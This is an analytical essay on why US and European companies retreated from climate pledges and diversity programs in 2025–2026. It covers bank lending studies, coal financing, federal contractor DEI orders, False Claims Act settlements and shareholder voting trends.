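European banks had the highest scores in the 2026 assessment, and banks from China and the United States had most of the lowest. Asianet Newsable attributes the European lead partly to regulation. EU rules require banks to disclose their financed emissions and how much they lend to high-emission sectors. A bank that has to publish its financed emissions every year has already done much of the work of setting a target, though the rules do not require one. It also cannot remove the figures when they become awkward, as Wells Fargo could.

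However, the scores probably exaggerate how much greener European banks are. The TPI Centre assesses banks only on what they publish, using dozens of yes-or-no questions, several of which are about whether the bank has disclosed its financed emissions or its exposure to polluting sectors. A bank that obeys EU law therefore gains points without lending any differently. In its *Banking tool* (2026) update, the centre also announced that it would replace the Australian, Brazilian and Indian banks it had assessed in 2025 with eight more European banks, and drop or reword some of the questions. Comparing one year's overall average with the next would therefore be misleading.

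Among the 26 banks the centre assessed in both years, Japanese banks had the highest average in 2025, at 27 percent of the questions, even though EU rules do not apply to them at home. Scores fell that year for both European and North American banks. Disclosure rules therefore do not stop a retreat, although they make it visible and may slow it.

The EU has also decided to delay and narrow its main law on sustainability reporting. Estelle Cantillon, an economist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, warned in 2025 that this could undo years of progress, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute. The United States had fewer rules to loosen. Only 8 percent of US financial institutions publish a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy, compared with 20 percent worldwide, Dinheiro Vivo reports. US bank regulators have also withdrawn their principles on climate risk.

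### Whether the pledges had changed lending

How much a bank gives up by dropping a climate target depends on whether the target had affected its lending. *Business as usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), the most thorough study of this, uses a confidential register of loans to companies in 19 European countries going back to 2018, along with data on European banks' worldwide lending by sector. The worldwide data matter because in 2018 less than a quarter of euro area banks' lending to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, went to companies inside the euro area.

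At first sight the pledges worked. Banks that had joined the NZBA cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20 percent. But lending to those sectors might have fallen without any pledge, for instance because the companies wanted to borrow less. To check this, the economists compared three things at once: lending before and after the pledge, in targeted sectors and other sectors, at member banks and non-members. In simplified form, the estimated effect is

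*(members' change in targeted sectors − members' change in other sectors) − (non-members' change in targeted sectors − non-members' change in other sectors)*

Suppose that member banks' lending fell by 20 percent in targeted sectors and 5 percent elsewhere, a gap of 15 percentage points. The estimated effect of the pledge is this gap minus the gap at banks that made no pledge. If the two gaps are equal, the estimated effect is zero.

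Sastry and colleagues found no sign that member banks withdrew from targeted companies more than other banks did. The researchers could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a difference of more than 2.6 percent, or 4 percent for mining companies. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest either, and they were slightly more likely than other banks to take on new clients in the high-emission sectors they had targeted.

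The economists also found that companies that borrowed from members did not become more likely to set climate targets of their own. This weakens an argument banks often make, that refusing loans is the wrong test because they prefer to keep polluting clients and persuade them to change. In another version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues report that the members' borrowers did not reduce their verified emissions and that members did not lend more to renewable energy projects. Joining did improve banks' reputations, raising a bank's ESG rating from MSCI, a large rating company, by 0.6 points out of 10.

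If non-members followed the members in lending less to polluters because the large banks had made it respectable, the comparison would miss that effect. The study also covers only European banks and the alliance's first few years, when many members had barely finished setting targets. It is still strong evidence that banks with and without pledges lent in much the same way.

Marcin Kacperczyk, a finance professor at Imperial College London, presented a different finding about credit in a 2025 lecture, based on his study of 22 banks worldwide that made net-zero commitments through the SBTi. After the banks committed, their high-emission borrowers found it harder to get credit, while the clients of other banks did not. According to ECGI's review of the lecture, the borrowers responded by reducing their debt and investment and holding more cash. They also published more statements and policies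 on sustainability, but hardly reduced their emissions.

The two findings may differ because the studies looked at different loans. Sastry and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research, including a paper Kacperczyk co-wrote, used syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks make together. These account for only about 15 percent of the lending in their own data. A bank could plausibly cut back on these prominent deals and go on lending as usual elsewhere. The studies also sampled different banks, and the SBTi asks for outside approval of a target, which the NZBA did not. But neither study found that a bank's pledge did much to reduce its clients' emissions.

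Some of the targets were easy to meet from the start. Of the 28 banks with a target for electricity companies in 2025, 27 were in line with the TPI Centre's global benchmark for limiting warming, but only four were in line with the benchmarks for their home regions. Power grids in rich countries are getting cleaner faster than the world average, so a bank there with mostly domestic clients could meet the global benchmark largely by waiting for the grid to get cleaner.

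### Whether companies with targets cut their emissions

The evidence is more mixed for companies outside finance. Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter (2026) followed roughly 2,000 large companies. The number with long-term net-zero targets rose from 70 at the end of 2019 to more than 1,200 by the end of 2024. According to Klement's summary of their results in *About those net zero targets*, a company's emissions were on average about 15 percent lower three years after it adopted a target, and its emissions intensity was nearly 10 percent lower, but neither fall was statistically significant.

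This negative result is weaker than the one for banks, where Sastry and colleagues could rule out all but a very small effect. Dietz and Hastreiter found a fall large enough to matter, but companies varied so much that it could be chance. More years of data may settle whether the fall is real. Even a statistically significant fall would not show that the target caused it, because a company that already plans to close a coal plant has good reason to announce a target first.

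Kacperczyk's figures suggest that companies choose their promises with care. Those with low emissions are much more likely to make a pledge, and many pick a past year of unusually high emissions as their baseline, which gives them a head start. Even so, about 72 percent of the companies with pledges had fallen behind their own planned reductions over the past decade.

Narrower rules may have done more than net-zero targets. Urgewald, a German campaign group, tracked the loans and underwriting that 744 banks provided to the coal industry. Canadian Mining Journal's *Coal bank financing holds near $117 billion despite pledges* gives these annual totals:

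| Banks based in | 2022 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 4.8 | 2.6 | −46% |
| Japan | 8.7 | 6.8 | −22% |
| United States | 13.6 | 16.7 | +23% |
| China | 69 | 75 | +8% |
| South Korea | 0.83 | 1.75 | +111% |

Banks with tighter restrictions on coal generally cut their coal financing. Malaysian banks reduced theirs by 88 percent after four of the country's largest lenders adopted such restrictions, and NatWest halved its own after promising in 2021 to phase out coal lending. A rule against financing coal is easier to check than a promise about average emissions in 2030, and loan officers can apply it to individual deals. The pattern may partly reflect which banks adopt strict policies, though, since those with few coal clients lose little business by doing so. Worldwide coal financing hardly changed, because banks in other countries, above all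 China, made up the difference.

If pledges affect lending through their exclusions, the change at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs could matter more than either bank's exit from the NZBA. But JPMorgan's coal financing was already 45 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, so its old policy cannot have been very strict.

Fossil fuel finance as a whole is growing again. Truthdig's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surges as Big Banks Retreat From Climate Pledges* reports that the 65 largest banks provided $906 billion in 2025, $65 billion more than the year before. Finance for companies that are expanding fossil fuel production and infrastructure rose by 27 percent to $508 billion. The abandoned pledges may explain little of this growth, although the campaigners who compiled the figures blame them. If the pledges had barely restrained lending, dropping them cannot have released much. Grist reports that most of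 the growth went to pipelines and terminals for exporting liquefied gas, which banks would have found attractive in any case.

### Business or politics

David Levy, a management scholar, argues that business considerations drove the retreat more than politics did. On this view, companies made their pledges when interest rates were low, investors were enthusiastic and clean energy seemed likely to be profitable. They dropped them when fossil fuels became more profitable and the pledges began to get in the way. An election might then affect when a company announced its decision, but not the decision itself.

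The finding that pledges hardly changed lending is consistent with banks abandoning them because of cost, since the cost can come late. A bank that set a 2030 target in 2022 could spend years on measurement and planning without refusing a single client. By 2026, with four years left, it would soon have had to start turning business away.

The timing supports Levy's view on targets. BP first weakened its climate goal 21 months before the election. Banks' target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, under a president who favored climate action. RBC and Scotiabank kept their targets for more than a year after leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and dropped them only after concluding that they would miss them or that the conditions for meeting them had not appeared.

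Returns on oil and gas explain why banks cut their own climate targets much better than they explain why banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Those returns did not change in the few weeks when the large US banks left, but the political risk of belonging to a climate alliance did. The Canadian banks show the difference best, since they left within weeks of the US banks, while those that dropped their targets did so much later. Wells Fargo is a mixed case. It dropped its targets ten weeks after leaving and gave practical reasons, but the new administration had at least made the announcement safer.

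The regional differences are harder to interpret. EU banks cut their coal finance by almost half while US banks increased theirs. This is evidence that politics and regulation mattered, because gas and coal companies can borrow from banks anywhere, so European and American banks should have followed the same opportunities if only profit mattered. But banks know their home markets best, and much of the new gas infrastructure is being built in North America, so US and Canadian banks also had more to gain. Neither explanation fits British banks well, since they raised their coal finance by 17 percent, and Barclays by 34 percent, although their government was not hostile to climate pledges.

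A government can punish a company for having a climate pledge, as Texas tried to do with BlackRock, but it can also make the pledge harder to keep by changing business conditions. Three of the five causes Scotiabank named for its retreat were government decisions: the cuts to US clean energy subsidies, the end of Canada's carbon tax, and the lack of a cap on oil and gas emissions. These decisions made the bank's target harder to reach by making it less profitable for its clients to reduce their emissions, though they didn't penalize the bank for having a target.

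## How federal pressure changed diversity programs

The federal government could put more direct pressure on diversity programs than on climate pledges. Many large US companies sell to the government, and it can attach conditions to anything it buys, including AI models. In 2025 the Trump administration began using federal contracts against DEI programs. By the end of March 2026 the term "DEI" had almost disappeared from large companies' annual reports, although the Justice Department had not yet announced its first settlement.

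### What the 2025 order requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether or not they have federal contracts. Contractors had further duties under Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965. They had to take active steps to remove barriers to hiring and promotion but could not use quotas or preferences, according to *The March 26, 2026 Executive Order on Federal Contractors*, a guide by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the new rules.

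Trump revoked Johnson's order with Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required the Labor Department to stop promoting diversity among contractors and stop holding them responsible for affirmative action. It also required agencies to add terms to every contract and grant in which the recipient certifies that it runs no unlawful DEI programs and agrees that its compliance with federal anti-discrimination laws is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

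The certification's text required little new of companies, which already had to obey those laws. A company could sign it truthfully and keep every lawful program, but the order did not say which programs were unlawful. In July 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, sent agencies a memo with examples, which Fairfax and Root Martinez consider little help. The memo says that some practices "may" break the law and that others do unless they meet narrow exceptions. Sixteen state attorneys general had already published their own guidance in February, arguing that the order conflated unlawful preferences with lawful ways to promote diversity.

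The order also required each agency to identify up to nine possible investigations of large institutions, including listed companies, foundations and wealthy universities. A company that advertised its diversity program therefore had reason to worry about being noticed, even if its lawyers thought the program was legal.

### How a false certification leads to triple damages

The False Claims Act of 1863 punishes companies that defraud the government. If a contractor falsely certifies that it does not discriminate and then sends an invoice, the government can treat the invoice as a false claim and sue for three times its loss. It can also seek a penalty for each false claim, which Mondaq's *DOJ Ramps Up Anti-DEI Enforcement* put at $14,308 to $28,618 in 2025.

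The way a court measures the government's loss matters much more than the penalties. Suppose a contractor sends 36 monthly invoices of $1 million each, and a court finds that the government lost $2 million because part of the money paid for an unlawful program. Triple damages would be $6 million, and the 36 penalties would add between about $515,000 and $1.03 million. But if the government persuaded the court that it would not have paid any of the invoices had it known about the program, its loss would be $36 million and triple damages would be $108 million.

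The government must prove that the contractor's certification was false, that the contractor knew this or recklessly disregarded whether it was false, and that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. The 2025 order makes contractors agree to materiality in advance, but that may not be enough. *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, a memo by Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy of the law firm Orrick, cites a 2016 Supreme Court decision under which labeling a requirement material is relevant but does not automatically decide the question. Many companies had also publicized their diversity programs for years while the government kept paying them, which a contractor could use as evidence that the programs did not matter to the government.

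Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money it recovers. This is a particular risk for a company with a diversity program, because its own managers know how the program works in practice. When the Justice Department launched its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative in May 2025 to bring cases of this kind, it "strongly" encouraged whistleblowers to file suits.

### What the 2026 order adds

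On 26 March 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which defines more precisely what contractors must avoid. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), bans "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity" in areas such as hiring, promotion, the choice of suppliers, and access to training, mentoring and clubs that the company sponsors. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently. A mentoring program open only to Black employees would clearly violate the ban, but one open to everyone probably would not.

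The order requires a clause in contracts and in subcontracts at every level, so it reaches companies that never deal with the government directly. Contractors must give agencies access to their records and report any subcontractor violations they know about or reasonably could know about. If a contractor breaks the clause, agencies must cancel or suspend its contracts, in whole or in part, and take steps to bar it from future ones. For a company that depends on government work, losing future contracts could be worse than paying triple damages.

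The 2026 order is narrower in some ways. Goldstein points out in *Executive Order 11246 Redux* that it omits sex discrimination and spreads enforcement, once handled by a single specialized office, across many agencies. The new clause therefore doesn't cover programs for women, although Title VII and the 2025 certification still apply to them. The 2026 order also covers only contracts, while the 2025 order covered grants too. According to the ACLU, agencies had to put the clause in new contracts worth $15,000 or more from 27 April 2026, and in existing contracts by 24 July.

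### How the government has used these powers

On 10 April 2026, IBM became the first company to settle, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First False Claims Act Case Targeting DEI Programs*. Deloitte and Lockheed Martin followed. Accenture has reached a similar settlement (Olson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*).

| Company | Announced | False Claims Act settlement | Conduct at issue goes back to |
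|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | April 2026 | About $17 million | 2019 |
| Deloitte | August 2026 | $21.5 million | 2017 |
| Lockheed Martin | November 2026 | $22 million | 2021, for its bonus program |

The government alleged that all three companies had linked managers' pay to demographic goals and had restricted some training or mentoring by race or sex. It also objected to IBM's "diverse interview slates", a policy of including women or members of minorities among the candidates interviewed for a job. This allegation is the most far-reaching, because a company can interview a diverse group and still hire the best candidate regardless of race.

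The Lockheed Martin case shows how a program whose written rules look neutral can lead to a federal claim. From 2021, managers nominated the top 20 percent of their employees for extra pay. The company then checked whether the mix of nominees by race and sex looked statistically unusual. If it did, the company asked managers to confirm that they had chosen on merit, without considering race or sex. But the Justice Department alleged that staff pressed managers to add or remove people because of their race, according to Boston 25 News' *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*.

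A former vice president, Tim Booher, started the case. He resigned in May 2023. In July 2024, four months before the election, he took his complaint to Andrea Lucas, then a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. He sued in October 2025 and will receive $4.4 million, a fifth of the False Claims Act settlement. That payment gives other managers with similar knowledge a good reason to consider suing.

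IBM and Lockheed Martin both denied the allegations. The settlements do not establish that any of the practices were illegal, because the companies paid before a court ruled. Both payments were also small compared with what the law allows. Nearly half of IBM's payment was restitution, so the company paid a little over twice the amount it was returning to the government, rather than three times. The Justice Department had given IBM credit for cooperating and for ending or changing several practices.

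Much of the conduct took place before the 2025 order, so the new certification cannot have covered it. The Justice Department relied instead on a promise that was already standard in federal contracts. Its *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026) says contractors had to certify that they would treat employees "without regard to" their race or sex. That language goes back to Johnson's order, which Trump revoked. The administration therefore did not need its new certification to bring these cases, although the new terms may make later ones easier to win.

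Ending a program also does not protect a company from this kind of claim, since the government can still pursue what it did in earlier years. One settlement may not end the matter either. Deloitte agreed to pay another $2.4 million to Indiana and Florida, and its federal agreement leaves the EEOC free to pursue the company over the same conduct, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Second DEI-Related False Claims Act Settlement*.

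The EEOC can also act against companies without federal contracts. It is suing Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast for inviting only women to a two-day networking event. It has asked a court to make Nike hand over information going back to 2018 about its workforce and diversity programs. Planned Parenthood of Illinois paid $500,000 after the agency accused it of, among other things, separating employees by race in mandatory discussion groups.

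Lucas, who now chairs the EEOC, wrote to the heads of the 500 largest US companies in February 2026, warning that DEI programs might be unlawful even under new names such as "Belonging". Lockheed Martin's payments in November included $7.5 million for more than 1,000 employees under a separate agreement with the EEOC. The agency called this its largest recovery for a group of workers in a case about DEI practices, according to FOX 4 News' *Lockheed Martin agrees to pay $29.5 million*.

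### The court challenges

In February 2025 a federal judge in Maryland blocked much of the 2025 order, but an appeals court suspended his ruling three weeks later. Other challenges have had more lasting success. The nonprofit Chicago Women in Trades sued, and in April 2025 a judge in Illinois stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification. By May 2026, according to the ACLU, courts had blocked similar certifications at eight federal agencies. The judges found the certifications vague, likely to discourage protected speech, or contrary to the laws that provided the money.

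These victories are of limited help to large companies. Most of the cases the ACLU cites are about grants to cities, counties and nonprofits, and none of the plaintiffs it names is a large company. A contractor that sues the government risks damaging a valuable relationship, while a city can expect its voters to approve. A coalition that includes groups representing contractors and subcontractors challenged the 2026 order on 20 April, arguing that the order violates the right to free speech and exceeds the president's powers. The case was still pending in May.

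Even if challengers defeated both orders completely, much of the legal risk would remain, because Title VII and the promises contractors had made under Johnson's order would still apply.

### What companies gave up

Companies most visibly changed their wording. Delikat and colleagues counted references to diversity in the 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024, 90 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, used "DEI" or a similar term. Among the 417 that filed between January and March 2026, 8 percent did. The share with any diversity-related disclosure fell much less, from 97 to 55 percent.

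Almost half of the companies that filed in early 2026 still wrote about diversity in some form but avoided the term. Three-quarters of the companies with such a disclosure used the word "inclusion", and just over half used "culture". They were less likely than in 2024 to mention diverse interview slates, hiring goals and employee groups, all of which the administration had criticized. Disclosures about equal pay hardly changed. Companies seem to have removed the subjects most likely to attract an investigation and kept the safer ones.

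The first settlement came after those reports, and Trump signed the 2026 order only five days before the end of the period Delikat and colleagues studied, so neither can explain the change. Companies changed their wording in response to a threat. The Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2025 that the Justice Department was investigating major companies, and Lucas sent her letter while many companies were preparing their filings. Some companies had begun cutting earlier. Fairfax and Root Martinez cite a November 2023 review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, which found companies covering fewer workforce topics and saying less about diversity targets. That was a year before the election, but several months after the Supreme Court's ruling on college admissions.

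Membership matters less for diversity programs, because most did not depend on a joint body. The closest equivalent is taking part in outside surveys that compare companies' progress on diversity. Fairfax and Root Martinez report that many companies have announced they will stop participating, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare them.

Targets carried more legal risk. After 2020, McDonald's, Nike, Starbucks and other companies linked executives' pay to the share of women and minorities in senior jobs. This made the goal credible, because executives lost money if they missed it. But if a manager's bonus depends on the number of Black employees promoted, an employee of another race who misses a promotion can argue that the manager had a financial reason to discriminate. By 2025 a number of companies had dropped these pay links or abandoned their representation goals. All three settlements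 in the table involved such pay links.

Companies' actual practices are much harder to establish. Fairfax and Root Martinez write that 97 percent of Fortune 500 companies were still promoting their diversity programs at the end of 2025, but the article they cite dates from December 2024, before Trump took office, so it cannot show that the programs survived his orders. They also cite a Forbes list from April 2025 of nearly 40 companies that had rolled back DEI. The list includes both companies that deleted a webpage or renamed a team and companies that dropped their diversity goals, so it does not show how much changed for employees.

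Asking companies about their programs is also a problem because they have had reasons both to overstate and to understate them. In the years after 2020, companies gained by exaggerating their commitment. Wells Fargo's shareholders sued over "sham" interviews, alleging that the bank had promoted its diversity efforts while using practices that only created an appearance of compliance. Since 2025, companies have had reason to tell investigators and the public that they have stopped their programs, and to tell their staff that little has changed. Respondents to anonymous surveys may be more candid, but they may not know what recruiters in other divisions are doing.

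The settlement documents give rare details about companies' internal practices. Deloitte's alleged workforce goals were not public, so anyone relying on the firm's public statements would have missed them. The settlements also record some definite retreats in practice. IBM ended or changed several of the practices at issue, and Lockheed Martin agreed to stop considering race or sex in hiring and promotion. But the settlements cover only companies the government investigated, so they are not evidence of what other companies did.

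Appointments to company boards are a better measure because outsiders can count them. According to Spencer Stuart's board index, which Fairfax and Root Martinez cite, the number of new S&P 500 directors from underrepresented minorities reached a record in 2021 and by 2025 had fallen to its level of a decade earlier. The fall is a substantial change in practice, but only at the very top of companies. The peak came three years before the election, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the Trump administration caused. Some companies that rushed to diversify their boards after 2020 may have had fewer seats left to fill.

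### Contractors and other companies

If federal contracts drove the retreat, companies that sell a lot to the government should have retreated further than similar companies that sell little to it. The fairest test would compare both groups before and after January 2025, as Sastry and colleagues compared banks with and without climate pledges.

Delikat and colleagues' comparison of 67 financial companies with the S&P 500 as a whole is a rough version of this test. Financial companies generally depend less on government contracts than defense or consulting firms do, although some large banks have such contracts.

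| Diversity-related disclosure in 10-K filings | Financial companies | Whole S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed entirely in 2025 | 4% | 19% |
| Kept but significantly revised in 2025 | 74% | 40% |
| Average cut in length, 2024 to 2025 | 42% | 34% |
| Still present in early 2026 | 60% | 55% |
| "DEI" or a similar term used in early 2026 | 9% | 8% |

The first row fits the idea that contracts mattered, since financial companies were much less likely to delete everything. The next two rows are evidence against it. In 2025, 78 percent of financial companies removed or significantly revised their disclosures, compared with 59 percent of the whole index, and the financial companies made larger cuts in length. By early 2026 the difference had almost disappeared.

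This comparison has serious limits. Financial companies differ from others in many ways besides their federal contracts, and the whole index includes them, so the comparison understates the gap. Delikat and colleagues say that the importance of federal contracts influenced how companies changed their reports in 2025, but so did the dates of their financial years and attention from activists. A 10-K also shows only what a company wrote, and contracts could have affected its hiring quite differently.

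Even a better comparison would probably underestimate the government's effect, because companies without federal contracts were under pressure too. The EEOC can investigate almost any large employer, and its chair's letter went to the 500 largest companies. The 2026 order makes the two groups harder to separate, since a company without a federal contract may be a subcontractor to one that has one. Large investors also eased their pressure on both groups to promote diversity. BlackRock and State Street cut references to DEI in their reports, and Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest firm advising investors on how to vote, stopped considering a board's diversity when it recommends directors.

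The figures suggest that contracts affected how quickly and completely companies removed diversity from their reports in the first year. The convergence in 2026 is better explained by pressures on all large companies, such as the threat from the EEOC, or by companies copying one another's language.

### Whether companies misjudged the risk

Law professors Fairfax and Root Martinez argue that many companies retreated without properly assessing how doing so could hurt them. Directors of US companies have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. The professors think boards considered the danger of keeping a diversity program but neglected the danger of dropping it. They criticize how boards decided, but do not claim that every company should have kept its program.

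Dropping a program carries legal risks. Employees can sue over discrimination the program might have prevented, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them about its commitment. Fairfax and Root Martinez also point to how customers and staff may react, using Target as their main example. They note that Texaco and Coca-Cola once paid close to $200 million to settle racial discrimination cases. That is several times as much as any of the DEI settlements in the table, so a board that worried only about the Trump administration could have been worrying about the smaller risk.

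But those two cases are more than 20 years old and involved widespread discrimination, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a company ends a mentoring program. The argument also depends on diversity programs preventing discrimination, which some may not do. Fairfax and Root Martinez themselves cite research on why many such programs fail.

Their evidence about how boards decided is also thin. They infer a lack of analysis partly from how abruptly companies retreated and how little they explained why. But a board that takes legal advice about whether its programs are discriminatory will normally keep the advice secret, since a plaintiff could use it in court. Delikat and colleagues recommend this kind of confidential review. Outsiders could therefore be unable to tell a careful decision from a panicked one.

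Caution also makes financial sense for some contractors, even if they would probably never be punished for keeping their diversity programs. Suppose a program saves a company $3 million a year through better recruitment and lower staff turnover, but keeping it creates a 1 percent chance each year that the company will lose a year's federal contracts. If the company earns $500 million a year from those contracts, its expected loss is $5 million, so it is better off dropping the program. If it earns only $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000, and it is better off keeping the program. Costco, whose board defended its diversity policies, is a retailer with much less to lose from a dispute over federal contracts than Lockheed Martin.

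Mondaq notes that False Claims Act suits are costly to defend even when they lack merit, and that many companies prefer to settle. In 2025 the Supreme Court also made discrimination suits easier for members of majority groups in parts of the country where courts had held them to a higher standard. The first settlements came after Fairfax and Root Martinez published their paper in January 2026, and they have strengthened the case for caution. They also support the professors' warning that a company can still face claims over its past conduct after ending its program.

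Whether the cautious advice was reasonable depends on which part of a program a company gave up. Dropping bonuses tied to racial goals, or opening a restricted mentoring program to everyone, removed a legal risk that existed before Trump returned to office. Deleting the word "DEI" offered less protection. The EEOC has warned companies about renaming old programs, and the Justice Department has said that "cosmetic changes" are no defense. Still, a company that says less about diversity may be less likely to attract an investigation.

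Companies have the weakest legal reason to end practices that do not select people by race or sex, such as recruiting at more universities, training staff about discrimination or checking whether qualified applicants are being turned away. The ACLU considers these practices lawful, and neither order's text forbids them. Ending them can create legal risk, because an employee suing for discrimination may cite the decision as evidence that the company did not take equal treatment seriously.

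## What shareholders, customers and employees did

Fairfax and Root Martinez argue that boards that dropped diversity programs worried about the government and overlooked everyone else who could hurt them. Banks and asset managers that gave up climate pledges faced a similar risk, since clients and shareholders had asked for those pledges. All of these groups had some way to penalize a company for retreating, but they used it unevenly.

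### BlackRock's climate-minded clients

The Japanese and European funds that asked BlackRock for environmental products were probably the most powerful supporters any of these pledges had, because they could move very large sums elsewhere. In 2021 Larry Fink promised to use BlackRock's shareholder votes to press companies on climate change, according to The Business Times. That year BlackRock supported more than 40 percent of environmental and social shareholder proposals.

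BlackRock's support for environmental and social shareholder proposals fell to about 21 percent in 2022, 7 percent in 2023, 4 percent in 2024 and under 2 percent in 2025, ESG Dive reports. In the year to June 2026 it backed one of 318 such proposals, according to its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). That figure includes Japanese companies for the first time, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but most of the fall had happened by 2023, well before the election.

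BlackRock says the proposals it rejected lacked economic merit, were too prescriptive, or dealt with risks the company was already managing. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) also said proposals had become more prescriptive, and thought many shareholders sympathized with the aim but disliked the wording. But BlackRock was also under political pressure. By the end of 2022, Texas lawmakers were investigating its climate commitments, and Republicans in Congress had subpoenaed it.

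BlackRock now has a separate voting program for clients who still wanted climate-minded voting. Its guidelines cover funds and accounts with explicit climate objectives, which hold $208 billion, about 2 percent of the money in BlackRock's index-tracking share funds and accounts. Clients with another $923 billion choose their own voting policies. Clients who wanted climate-minded voting kept it for their own shares, but they no longer determined how BlackRock voted the rest.

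The money that Republican treasurers withdrew from BlackRock does not fully explain its retreat, because its ESG funds had taken in far more in 2021. But the treasurers' political allies could also investigate and sue the company, a threat that a Dutch or Japanese pension fund could not easily match. Since then, investors across the industry have also been withdrawing tens of billions of dollars from ESG funds each quarter, according to The Business Times.

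### How support for shareholder proposals fell

Shareholders in a US company can put a proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting. Most of these proposals are not binding, even if they win a majority, so shareholders use them mainly to bargain. A board that expects an embarrassing result may offer a concession if the shareholder withdraws the proposal. In 2021, for example, Citi's shareholders withdrew a proposal when the bank announced its net-zero goal. Shareholders have much more leverage when a proposal is likely to get 40 percent of the vote than when it is likely to get 10 percent.

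In 2021 nearly half of environmental proposals won a majority, according to Ahmadi (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season*. None did in 2026. Proposals in favor of DEI lost support as well. Bell and Grasso (2026), in *How DEI Shareholder Proposals Are Faring in 2026*, give average support for several kinds:

| The proposal asks the company to publish | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on whether its DEI efforts work | 36.9% | 14.3% | None filed |
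| Data on its workforce by race and sex | 45.5% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| Pay gaps by race and sex | 38.7% | 28.0% | No vote |

In 2022, shareholders filed 40 requests for a racial equity audit, an outside review of how a company's policies affect racial minorities, and support for these requests averaged 46 percent. Shareholders filed none in the 2026 season up to the end of May.

Pro-DEI filings of all kinds fell from about 47 in the 2025 season to 10 by that point in the next. Bell and Grasso suggest that some investors feared legal trouble if they seemed to be asking for quotas, and that the large asset managers had become more selective. They also suggest that part of the decline reflects earlier success, because many companies had already published the data or carried out the audit that shareholders wanted, which left fewer companies to ask.

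The groups that file proposals also became more cautious. As You Sow filed 58 proposals in 2025, down from 99 the year before. Its chief executive, Andrew Behar, said the group had "tempered down some of our asks", according to Insurance Journal's *DEI Purge Drives 34% Drop in Pro-ESG Investor Proposals* (2025).

The rules for shareholder proposals also changed in November 2025, when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission mostly stopped giving their view on whether a company could lawfully leave a proposal off its ballot. Shareholders filed about 789 proposals on all subjects in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

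### The votes of 2026

Shareholders had voted on about 135 environmental and social proposals by the end of May 2026, according to *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (Perry, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). None of the proposals passed, although one on climate got 47 percent of the vote. More than a third came from opponents of ESG. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026), which covers almost the whole year to June, finds a similar gap between supporters and opponents of ESG.

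| Count | Proposals | Votes | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Anti-ESG | About 50 | 1.7% |
| Perry and colleagues | Pro-ESG | About 80 | 13.3% |
| Bell and Grasso | Anti-DEI | 22 | About 1% |
| Bell and Grasso | Pro-DEI | 5 | About 13% |
| Morningstar | Environmental and social, from anti-ESG filers | About 49 | 1.2% |
| Morningstar | Environmental and social, from other filers | Under 100 | 18.0% |

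The counts differ partly because Bell and Grasso sort proposals differently from Perry and colleagues. Bell and Grasso's anti-DEI group is mostly proposals about discrimination against people for their social or political views, and Perry and colleagues put many of these in a separate category. Perry and colleagues' narrower anti-DEI group averaged 1.26 percent.

Support for conventional proposals may have stopped falling. Morningstar's figure of 18.0 percent is slightly higher than the 16.8 percent it was in 2025, and Ahmadi finds that average support for environmental proposals rose by a third, to 16.5 percent. But two years earlier, shareholders voted on more than 300 conventional environmental and social proposals. If filers have since dropped the ones most likely to do badly, the average would rise even if no investor had changed its mind.

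The number of proposals is a poor measure of how many shareholders care about these issues. Three activists filed more than 60 percent of the anti-ESG proposals, and four organizations, including As You Sow, filed or co-filed at least 80 percent of the environmental proposals that reached a ballot.

### Why Costco's vote was not a demand to keep DEI

On 23 January 2025, two days after Trump signed the order on contractors' diversity programs, Costco's shareholders rejected a proposal from a conservative think tank, with more than 98 percent of the votes against it. The think tank had asked the company to report on the risks of keeping its diversity policies, and the board had opposed the proposal.

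Shareholders reject most proposals about DEI from either side, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they endorse DEI. In 2026 about 99 percent of votes went against the average anti-DEI proposal and about 87 percent against the average pro-DEI one. If the same shares had been voted on each, at least 86 percent would have opposed both. Most shareholders seem to prefer leaving the question to management.

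Large investors usually vote as the board recommends. BlackRock did so on about 88 percent of all the proposals it considered in the year to June 2026. At Costco, the board wanted to keep the company's diversity policies, so a shareholder who cared about DEI and one who simply trusted the board would have voted the same way.

A better test would be a vote at a company whose board had cut its DEI programs. Bell and Grasso track proposals that ask companies to report on their DEI policies, and in some cases to explain the analysis behind any changes. The only such proposal voted on in 2025 got 18.2 percent support, and the two in 2026 averaged 6.1 percent. Three votes are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that shareholders wanted to challenge a retreat.

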